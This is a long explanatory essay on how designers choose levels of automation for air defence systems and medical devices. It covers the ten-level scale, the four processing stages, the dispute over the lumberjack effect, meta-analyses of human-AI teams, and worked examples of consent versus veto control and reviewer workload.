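# Choosing levels of automation in lethal and medical human-machine interfaces

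## What a level of automation is and how to describe a system by it

A level of automation describes how much of a task a machine performs and how much a person performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) illustrates the idea with an anaesthesiologist choosing a drug dose for a patient in surgery and an air defence operator deciding whether to shoot at an aircraft that may be hostile. A machine can contribute a little to either decision, by displaying a blood pressure or a radar track, or it can make the decision itself.

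Designers of these interfaces have to decide how much of a life-and-death decision the machine should make and how much to leave to a person. The division that performs best on average may leave nobody able to catch the machine's errors or fairly answer for them, so designers have to weigh oversight and responsibility along with performance. Engineers have long known that this is hard. In a report on warfare with networked forces, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed choosing appropriate levels of automation among ten problems that could significantly affect how operators perform.

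### Automation, operators and the loop

Automation means a machine doing all or part of a function that a person did or could do. The definition applies however simple the machine is. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, used nearly the same definition at a forum recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*. His example was Austria's 1849 attack on Venice with unmanned balloons carrying explosives.

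The operator is the person who uses the interface and can act on, approve or stop what the machine proposes. The operator may be a soldier, doctor or nurse, and is often the patient when the device is worn on the body. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. For example, a program that displays a suggested dose but has no connection to the infusion pump is decision support.

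Once the machine can act as well as advise, two arrangements are common. Under control by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. Under control by veto, the machine acts unless the operator stops it within a set time. The screen may show the same recommendation under both, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an air defence operator is too distracted or confused to respond, the system holds fire under consent and fires under veto. Neither default is always safe, because holding fire spares a misidentified airliner but also lets a real missile through.

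Military writers use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" for much the same pair, and Ito described both for unmanned vehicles. In Ito's management by exception, the system starts to carry out its decision and the operator can override it. This is a weaker safeguard than a pause before the act, at least for acts that nobody can undo. A gunner who overrides after the gun has fired can prevent only the next burst, whereas a nurse who stops an infusion after ten seconds still prevents most of the dose.

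People who write about weapons often describe this in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until that person does something, which covers manual control and control by consent. A person is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person supervises it and can stop it, as in control by veto. A person is "out of the loop" if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. These phrases describe only the formal arrangement. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, point out that people who only monitor lose track of what is happening, so someone nominally in the loop can in practice be out of it.

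### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviews how people control remote-controlled underwater vehicles, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors, with varying amounts of help from a computer. The table below paraphrases the scale's ten levels in the version that Parasuraman and colleagues made standard.

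| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few | Chooses among the few and carries out the choice |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or refuses |
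| 6 | Carries out its recommendation after a set time | Can veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the act afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report | Learns whatever the machine passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the operator | Nothing |

At level 2, an anaesthesia workstation might list every drug and dose range that suits the patient's weight and condition. It doesn't recommend any of them, but the list already has some influence, because a busy doctor may not think of an option that is missing from it. At level 4, the workstation displays a single dose. The doctor still sets the pump by hand, but the mental work is now mostly checking the displayed dose.

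Level 5 is control by consent, and level 6 is control by veto. An air defence computer at level 6 announces that it will engage a track, and does so unless the operator vetoes it before a countdown ends. The scale does not account for the length of that countdown, so a ten-minute window and a five-second window both count as level 6, although an operator could make several telephone calls in ten minutes and barely read the screen in five seconds.

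At level 7 the computer fires and then reports that it has fired, so the operator can affect only what happens after that shot. At level 10, as with an airbag, the operator gets no report and has no way to intervene.

The ten levels differ in more than one way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the machine narrows the choice, and levels 4 to 6 differ in who has to do something before the action happens. At levels 7 to 9 the machine acts independently, and the levels differ only in what the operator hears about it. The numbers therefore only rank the levels. Going from 2 to 3 shortens a list, while going from 5 to 6 lets the machine act when the operator does not respond, which is a much larger change for a weapon or a drug.

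### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't specify which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The ten-level scale mainly describes the last two, but the degree of automation can vary in the first two as well. In acquiring information, a modestly automated system might steer a sensor across an area, and a more automated one might filter out readings it classes as unimportant. In analysis, a simple program extends a trend line a few minutes ahead, and a more advanced one merges a dozen measurements into one risk score.

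The stages can sit at different levels because a designer can build each one separately. A bedside monitor may measure blood pressure automatically every minute but recommend no treatment. A surgical robot may cut automatically along a path that a surgeon planned by hand. The label "highly automated" would fit only some stages of either system. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley goes further and has designers set the level separately for each function, such as recognising objects, guidance and targeting, and allows it to shift over time as needs change.

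Researchers who want a single ranking combine stage and level into a "degree of automation". A system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level or automates a later stage. Software that recommends a target therefore ranks above software that only highlights unusual radar tracks.

In a typical land-based missile battery used against aircraft and missiles, the radar searches the sky and tracks whatever it finds without anyone pointing it, and a transmitter sends coded queries that friendly aircraft should answer. Information acquisition is therefore almost fully automatic, and the operator sees symbols on a screen instead of raw echoes. Analysis is also highly automatic. Software computes each object's speed, height and course, compares them with stored profiles and labels the object friendly, hostile or unknown, though an operator can usually change the label.

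Such batteries offer a choice of automation level for selecting an action. The computer ranks the threats and recommends which to engage. In a semi-automatic setting (level 5) it waits for the operator's approval, and in an automatic setting (level 6) it engages unless the operator stops it. Carrying out the action is again close to fully automatic, because no person could steer an interceptor at those speeds.

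So the operator has most of the formal authority at one stage out of four, and the decision at that stage depends on the earlier ones. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the operator at level 5 is asked to approve an attack on a supposed missile. Describing the battery as "level 5, human in the loop" would be correct but would omit the stage where this error began.

An automated insulin pump is a closed-loop medical device, meaning that it measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, and either too little or too much can kill them. In the common "hybrid" design, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, with no action by the wearer. Software then estimates where the glucose level is heading. Both information stages are therefore almost wholly automatic. The important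 exception is that the pump cannot detect that its wearer is about to eat.

Because of that gap, decisions about background insulin and meals have different levels of automation at the selection stage. For background insulin, the pump raises, lowers or suspends delivery without the wearer's approval. The wearer can look up what it has done, as at level 8, and an alarm sounds when the software predicts a dangerous low, which is closer to level 9. For meals, the wearer enters an estimate of the carbohydrates, the software calculates a dose, and the wearer confirms it, as at level 5. A small motor carries out both kinds of decision automatically.

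The pump therefore has two levels within the same stage, one for each kind of decision. If it works at five-minute intervals, it makes 288 background decisions a day, and each can partly correct the one before. The missile battery makes very few decisions to fire, and none of them can be corrected. The pump's background control ranks above the battery on the ten-level scale, but the ranking is of little use for judging which of them needs closer supervision.

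### A separate scale for medical robots

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of automation for medical robots "to stimulate discussions". They noted that medical robots had no defined levels, while road vehicles already had them in a standard from the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | Name | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
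| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Remote-operated arm that scales down the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control, and the robot guides or limits the movement | Arm that resists movement outside a safe region |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The person starts and monitors a task that the robot performs | Suturing along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
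| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot produces strategies, and the person selects or approves one | Powered leg that senses the wearer's wish to move |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A robotic counterpart of a surgeon in training |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot surgeon, which in 2017 was science fiction |

Other researchers adopted the scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a version of it to sort the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. It put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. This version starts at level 1, so the 42 include robots that only follow the surgeon's hand, which Yang and colleagues put at level 0. One of the level 3 robots generates a plan for a joint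 replacement and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The FDA's own terminology was coarser. Since 2015 the agency had preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that they all needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control.

Different readers of the scale put that bone-milling robot at different levels. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robots that mill bone at level 4, together with the lasers that reshape the cornea, because the machine and not the hand alters the tissue. The wording of Yang and colleagues favours level 3, because the surgeon approves the plan and the robot makes no medical decision of its own. Most of this disagreement disappears when the stages are rated separately, because each side rates the whole robot by a single stage. Selecting the plan is under control by consent,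 and carrying it out is almost fully automatic.

Gumbs and colleagues also observe that a cardiac pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. This seems to conflict with the description of level 5 as science fiction, but Yang and colleagues had in mind a robot that could do everything a general surgeon does, whereas a pacemaker does one narrow task. The scale does not distinguish how broad a machine's job is from how independently the machine does it.

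The levels also do not capture risk, which depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues state in their review. The three level-3 robots they cover prepare bone, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles, and an error in harvesting follicles is not comparable to an error in the other two tasks. Yang and colleagues had earlier noted that level 3 means something quite different for a robot that helps at home than for one that performs surgery.

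Even within one specialty, the levels can be too coarse. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026), on robots that place dental implants, divides level 2 into semi-active machines, which the surgeon first positions in the patient's mouth, and active ones, which move to the site on their own. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, rates a device separately on generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it, instead of giving it a single number. This is close to the four stages but usefully adds monitoring, the work most often left to people when a machine takes over the rest.

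### Objections to describing systems by levels

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to arranging the scale as a single line from full human control to full automation, because this implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this way of thinking "mind-limiting" and admits to having repeated it in textbooks. His counterexample is a surgical robot, which is highly automated and also gives the surgeon more control, allowing finer cuts in places that are difficult to reach.

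Shneiderman draws two axes, one for automation and one for human control. The usual goal is a high level of both, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, while a land mine has little of either. Shneiderman also marks two danger zones at the edges, excessive automation and excessive human control. The flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which was missing from the pilots' manual, is an example of excessive automation. Human control is excessive where a simple interlock would have prevented a fatal mistake.

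The objection is right about the surgical robot, but its reach is limited for the systems at issue here. Shneiderman puts pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons in the corner with high automation and low human control, because they have to act before a person could. For these he accepts the trade and looks for safety in careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. And where automation does increase control, the four stages often explain how. The surgical robot automates part of the execution and leaves the selection of each cut to the surgeon. The two axes are most useful as a warning against reading a low level as proof of good human control. An operator at level 1 with a bad display may control very little. (For weapons, Noel Sharkey has proposed a scale that ranks the human side directly, by the kind of control a person has over an attack.)

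Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study joint work between people and machines, have a different complaint. They argue that levels divide a task into human and machine shares as if these were independent, when in practice each party relies on the other throughout. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from these dependencies: what each party needs to observe and predict about the other, and how it can redirect the other's work. Canellas and Haga make the same criticism by contrasting "who does what" with "how to work together".

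Canellas and Haga illustrate the problem with a two-person team. Your teammate has all the instructions for an assignment and you have none. You know that your teammate may become unable to continue, that you will then have to finish the assignment immediately and without warning, and that any failure will be entirely your fault. Canellas and Haga were thinking of partly automated cars and the fatal crashes of drivers who were supposed to be supervising them. They trace the problem to what researchers call leftover allocation, in which engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the remaining tasks to a person, whether or not those tasks make up a job that anybody could do.

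The missile battery has dependencies of this kind. The operator needs to know why the software labelled a track as hostile, for example because the aircraft failed to answer a coded query. The software has no access to a telephone call in which another unit reported that one of its aircraft had a broken transponder. The label "Level 5" applies to the battery whether or not its interface lets the operator bring these two facts together.

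The critics disagree on the remedy. Shneiderman cites Johnson and colleagues but rejects their view of computers as teammates, arguing that designers who drop it will be clearer about human responsibility. This objection has some force for a weapon or a drug pump, since nobody can hold software to account. Most of the interdependence argument still holds, though, because an operator can depend on an instrument, and the instrument on the operator's input, even if the instrument is not a teammate.

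The strongest criticism of levels comes from people who have tried to use them in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), report that several airlines wrote fixed levels of cockpit automation into their policies but later dropped them and let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the resulting combinations don't fit a single scale from low to high automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked if anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

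Separate levels for each stage would partly address this. Jamieson and Skraaning considered that solution but objected that, with enough separate scales, each description fits only one system, and general predictions about human performance are no longer possible. They see this as a nearly fatal flaw because they judge levels by their predictive value.

### What the defenders say, and what levels are good for

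The main prediction made by defenders of the levels is that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails, because operators by then have less situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The support for it came from a pooled analysis of 18 studies. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of these had used participants other than students. They tabulated the results of those four and their own nuclear control-room experiment, and all but three entries showed no ordered relationship with the amount of automation.

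Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who also wrote the pooled analysis, replied to the full report of the nuclear experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The prediction is about what happens when automation fails, but in the experiment a valve in the plant failed while the software that helped the operators kept working. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and its questions on situation awareness were about which readings were important, not what they currently were. The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern.

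These are good objections to the experiment, but they do not show whether the effect holds for trained professionals in complex real settings. Wickens and colleagues conceded that this question was still open. A hospital or an air defence unit that relies on the prediction is extrapolating, mostly from students doing laboratory tasks.

David Kaber, whose 2018 article started much of this argument, offered a more modest defence of levels, which Jamieson and Skraaning report in order to dispute it. He argued that levels are handy and that designers have nothing better to replace them with. Jamieson and Skraaning rightly call the second claim weak, because the lack of an alternative does not make a bad forecast more accurate. The claim that levels are handy is more convincing if it means handy for description. Sheridan seems to have wanted no more than that. Canellas and Haga quote his 2018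 comment that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, hoped for more, and argued that a model that is simpler in some respects and more detailed in others could guide design.

*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) reviews the 2018 debate and shows where the two camps overlap. Endsley kept levels as one variable in a broader model. Neelam Naikar objected that levels show who does what but not who *could* do what, which matters when people and machines hand work back and forth. Mary Cummings, who had argued in 2006 that the level that looks most effective may not be the most ethical, now saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Kaber proposed using levels in the concept phase to list the feasible ways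 of dividing the work, then using coactive design and similar methods for detailed design and prototype tests.

A list of levels makes a designer consider options that might otherwise be missed, such as a battery that recommends but cannot fire, or a pump that asks before large doses but not small ones. It also gives soldiers, doctors, engineers and lawyers a common way to say what happens if the operator does nothing. For that purpose, the description has to name the decision and the stage, and include what the number leaves out: how long the operator has, what the operator can see, and whether anyone can undo the act. In a rough description of the insulin pump, selection of background insulin is at level 8. The pump makes a new decision every five minutes and displays recent doses, and the wearer can suspend delivery at any time but cannot take back insulin already in the body. Selection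 of meal insulin is at level 5, with no time limit, and the proposed dose is only as good as the wearer's estimate of the meal.

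## Finding the level at which people and machine perform best together

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their four stages to help designers choose a level of automation as well as describe one, and their 2000 paper includes a procedure for choosing. The designer picks a stage, proposes a level for it and works out how well people would perform at that level. If they would perform badly, the designer changes the level and checks again. After finding a level at which people would perform well, the designer considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and may change the level again. The designer then repeats these steps for each of the other stages.

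### The selection procedure

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants software to help nurses dose heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding when the dose is too high. The laboratory already measures clotting automatically, so the designer focuses mainly on the third stage, selecting the next dose. A reasonable first proposal is level 4, where the software only recommends a dose.

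Parasuraman and colleagues first consider four effects on people. Automation should reduce workload, but badly designed automation adds work at the busiest moments, for example if a nurse has to type in six readings before the software will recommend anything. It can also reduce situation awareness, because people are less likely to notice a change they didn't make themselves. A nurse may not know that the last dose was unusually high if the pump chose it, but would probably remember if they had chosen it themselves. The other two effects are complacency, when people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and loss of skill, when they no longer practise what the machine does for them.

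These effects usually leave a range of acceptable levels. Workload tends to set the lower bound, and the other three the upper bound. Suppose nurses on a busy ward make too many arithmetic errors at levels 1 to 3, but stop reading the clotting results at level 7, where the pump changes the dose and reports it afterwards. The designer can then choose from levels 4 to 6.

The machine's reliability and the severity of its errors narrow the range of suitable automation levels. Automation's benefits to people depend on the machine usually being right, and nurses who see the software make several errors may stop using it even for the patients it handles well. Parasuraman and colleagues weigh errors by risk, which is an error's severity multiplied by its probability. An error with a severity of 100 that happens once in 1,000 decisions carries the same risk as one with a severity of 1 that happens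 once in ten.

If the risk is low, they accept full automation of the decision, which also gives the operator more time for other decisions. If the risk is high, the designer should move towards the lower bound. For air traffic control, they think software should go no further than suggesting a manoeuvre, except in low-risk situations. They accept much higher levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided the software is reliable.

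This calculation has to use the probability that an error gets past the operator. That probability depends on the level of automation as well as the machine, so a designer can't get it from the software's test results alone.

Parasuraman and colleagues make an exception for high-risk decisions that people cannot make in time. When instruments in a nuclear reactor detect certain serious faults, control rods automatically drop into the core and stop the reaction, because operators cannot reliably respond fast enough. A high level of decision automation is also acceptable if nobody will ever have to step in. But if a person may have to take over, even if only in abnormal conditions, Parasuraman and colleagues consider it unsuitable unless the designer can show that operators will keep their awareness and skills.

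A missile battery can fall under both the exception and the rule. An interceptor may have to launch within seconds, yet the crew has to step in if the software misclassifies an airliner as a missile. The procedure doesn't resolve this conflict. The reactor is an easier case because an unnecessary shutdown mostly means lost electricity, while an unnecessary launch can kill people.

The procedure also needs a lot of data about how people perform at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need large amounts of such data, matched to each new design, and that the data would probably never exist. They think the warning has proved correct.

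### What 18 experiments found when researchers pooled them

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until it fails. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher outcome, −1 if always with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent order.

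Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better at the highest than at the other two, which don't differ. Of the three pairs of conditions, two are in the expected order, none is in the opposite order, and one is tied on the outcome. Tau is then 2/√(3 × 2), or .816, as it is in several of the 18 experiments. The team averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the expected direction.

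| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Probability of such a result by chance (one-tailed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The first result is strong, but the others are much less secure. The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the probabilities for breakdowns and situation awareness to about .06 and .10, and neither would pass the usual threshold of .05. The figure for workload is doubtful even for a one-tailed test, because the test statistic printed with it (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a probability of about .11.

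Tau also measures only the order of the results. A condition that saves two seconds and one that saves two minutes get the same rank if both differences are significant, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about using the ranking method for this kind of inference. A designer can't use a tau of −.337 to calculate risk, because it doesn't measure how many more errors people make.

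The team thought the most promising result came from six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. For example, one condition might show where two aircraft will come too close, and another might tell the pilot to climb. In these six, the average tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team explained the result by saying that people remember what they work out themselves better than what they are given, so an operator who has been choosing the actions understands the situation better when the machine stops.

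The −.90 is weak evidence for such a steep drop at the boundary. Judging by the individual experiments' results, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory of two members of the team. The boundary still makes psychological sense, and designers have good reason to be careful there.

The pooled results also did not support the common advice that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase seemed to add both benefit and risk, even at low levels. Where taking over from failed automation is a serious concern, the team recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

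### Wrong guidance, and a display that helped

The pooled figure on failures covers only cases where automation broke down completely and the operator had to do the task by hand. In weapons and medicine, a machine that keeps working but gives the wrong answer is often the greater worry. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes two experiments on this kind of failure.

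In the first experiment, people steered a simulated NASA robotic arm past obstacles. They did it by hand, with an orange line on the screen that showed the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After training and six trials in which everything worked, the seventh trial used the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed.

The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy in the earlier trials but did worst in the seventh. The line alone improved routine performance and reduced performance only slightly when it was wrong. This fits the idea of a boundary between information and action, since people with the line still had to move the arm themselves.

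The second experiment had 48 participants with experience of air traffic control. A program recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After a period without errors, it recommended one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, with little indication of height, so half of the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes. Participants without the side view did much worse at the first failure than they had while the program was right. The side view prevented much of this drop and slightly improved routine performance.

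So the right level depends on the display as well as on the task. A designer who tests level 4 with a poor display may reject the level because of the display's faults. But the experiment did not show that with a lower degree of automation, its failure would have hurt performance less, because it didn't include a failure of software that only assesses the situation. Wickens acknowledges that the full comparison still has to be done.

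### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. It reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, once with a manual procedure and three times with software that did progressively more of the work. More automation did not worsen performance when a valve failed or reduce workload. Situation awareness went up, contrary to the prediction.

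*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also describes an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient, with no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload. The researchers acknowledge that most participants in that experiment were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that participants worked alone and didn't have to use the software. In a third study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators mostly supported it. The researchers flagged 17 occasions when the operators had probably lost track of events. After experts examined these occasions, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

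Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve, rather than the software, had failed in the main experiment. They also questioned the experiment's sample size. With only eight crews, it could easily have missed a real difference, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that automation does no harm. Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had applied stricter standards to studies that supported the effect than to those that did not.

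The objection about the valve is partly right. Automation often goes wrong because equipment it relies on has failed, so a stuck valve is a realistic event to study. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach. But the Turkish aircraft's automation acted on false information, while the nuclear software kept supporting the crews correctly after the valve stuck. The experiment therefore mainly showed how automation affects people dealing with a fault outside the automation. All four scenarios also involved a stuck valve, so the crews may have been expecting one after the first.

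The two sides also treat the operators' own opinions differently. The crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger (a p-value below .005) than for the rise in measured awareness (.05). Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. This is defensible because people can misjudge their own performance, but it is hard to justify discounting the stronger result while relying on the borderline one.

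Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that the evidence does not support applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They have a good case that evidence is scarce, as the other studies with professional participants add little. One had six participants, and another had three for each level of automation. A third tested 20 air traffic controllers, who did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without it, but the difference was not significant, so the pooled analysis counted it as zero.

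A better test would use experienced operators, compare several degrees of automation, and make the software itself fail once without warning. Until someone runs such a test for the kind of system in question, a designer has more reason to assume the trade-off exists than to ignore it. A hospital or army that wrongly assumes it will spend money on extra tests and perhaps lose some efficiency, but if the designer wrongly ignores it, operators may first discover it in an emergency.

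### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

Engineers in this field have often assumed that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

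The combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), and worse still on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or image, the average effect was positive but not significantly different from zero. Deciding whether to fire or which dose to give is much closer to choosing among fixed options.

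When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This is likely because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

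In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to level 4 or 5. The evidence therefore applies directly to the usual arrangement, in which the software recommends and a person decides, but hardly at all to control by veto.

Newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. On decision tasks, AI alone was already significantly better than people alone. As AI improves, more decisions are likely to resemble the hotel reviews, where giving the person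 the final say lowers the average score.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did significantly better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports setting automation levels separately for each stage, though the association can't show that the division caused the improvement. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was not significant. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but made no significant difference in the earlier one. Only 30 papers were checked at each step of the 2026 analysis's automated process, so some of these details may change.

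These results do not justify removing the operator wherever AI has the higher score. The "better of the two" is a demanding comparison because researchers learn which one won only after the experiment, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. The experiments also varied widely, and many used members of the public recruited online, who gained less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 data. Most importantly for weapons and medicine, an average score usually treats all errors alike, so a program that is right more often than a doctor may still make the few errors that kill patients.

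### An invented example with 10,000 decisions

The invented figures below illustrate the effect of unequal errors. Suppose that a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong, and that whenever the operator stops a wrong decision, the right one replaces it.

Under control by consent, the operator has to look at every proposal. They catch 60% of the machine's errors, so 80 get through, and wrongly override 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors. Under control by veto, the operator can let proposals pass without studying them. They catch 20% of the machine's errors, so 160 get through, but wrongly stop 0.1% of the correct decisions, which adds about 10 errors.

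| Arrangement | Machine errors that get through | Correct decisions wrongly overridden | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Control by consent | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Control by veto | 160 | 10 | 170 |

Veto has the fewest errors, but the choice of level also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An uncaught machine error, such as a shot at an airliner, may do far more harm than a wrong override, such as a blocked shot at a missile that another battery can still hit.

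Suppose a wrong override does 1 unit of harm and an uncaught machine error does k units. Total harm is then 80k + 98 under consent and 160k + 10 under veto, so consent is better when k is above 1.1. If k is 10, the totals are 898 for consent and 1,610 for veto, so consent leads to less harm despite producing more errors. If k is below 0.25, the machine alone leads to the least harm.

The threshold moves when the machine improves. Suppose it makes only 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, while the operator catches and overrides at the same rates as before. Under consent, the operator now misses 8 errors and adds about 100. Under veto, the operator misses 16 and adds about 10. Both arrangements produce more errors than the machine alone, much as in the experiments where AI was the stronger party. Consent is still better than veto if an uncaught error is more than about 11 times as harmful as a wrong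 override, which could easily be true if the error is a fatal overdose and the override only delays treatment briefly.

The operator's catch rate matters just as much. If complacency under consent cut it from 60% to 40% in the original example, the threshold would double to 2.2. A heavy workload could also lower the catch rate. Approving 10,000 proposals at ten seconds each takes nearly 28 hours, so an operator who has to get through them in a single shift will not examine them as carefully as a volunteer who sees 50 in a laboratory. The designer therefore has to measure the catch rate at the pace and volume of the real job before using it to choose between consent and veto.

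## Checking whether the person can still catch the machine's errors

A formal right to approve or veto the machine's proposals doesn't show that the operator decides anything. Suppose a dosing program is wrong in 2 of 100 proposals. One doctor checks all 100, refuses the two wrong ones and approves 98. Another doctor checks nothing, refuses two at random and also approves 98. The hospital's records show the same approval rate for both, although the second doctor will usually have let both errors through. Records are even less informative when the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it before a countdown ends, because an operator who lets the countdown run out may have agreed with the machine or may have been looking at another screen.

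So the test is what the operator would do when the machine is wrong. To stop a good share of wrong proposals, an operator needs enough time to check them, enough information that doesn't depend on the machine, and enough skill and motivation to disagree with it. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A skilled doctor can't review a patient's history in five seconds, and an hour doesn't help an operator whose only evidence is the machine's own label.

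### Enough time

Suppose software produces 300 recommendations a day, and two reviewers on eight-hour shifts have to approve or refuse each one. They might be pharmacists screening prescriptions or officers reviewing proposed targets. They have 16 hours between them, which leaves 192 seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 96 recommendations (32%) and have no time for the other 204.

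If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are six errors a day. Reviewers who pick recommendations at random will catch at most 32% of the errors on average, or about two a day, even if they find every error in the ones they check. Checking every recommendation would take 50 hours a day, too much for six reviewers even if they took no breaks.

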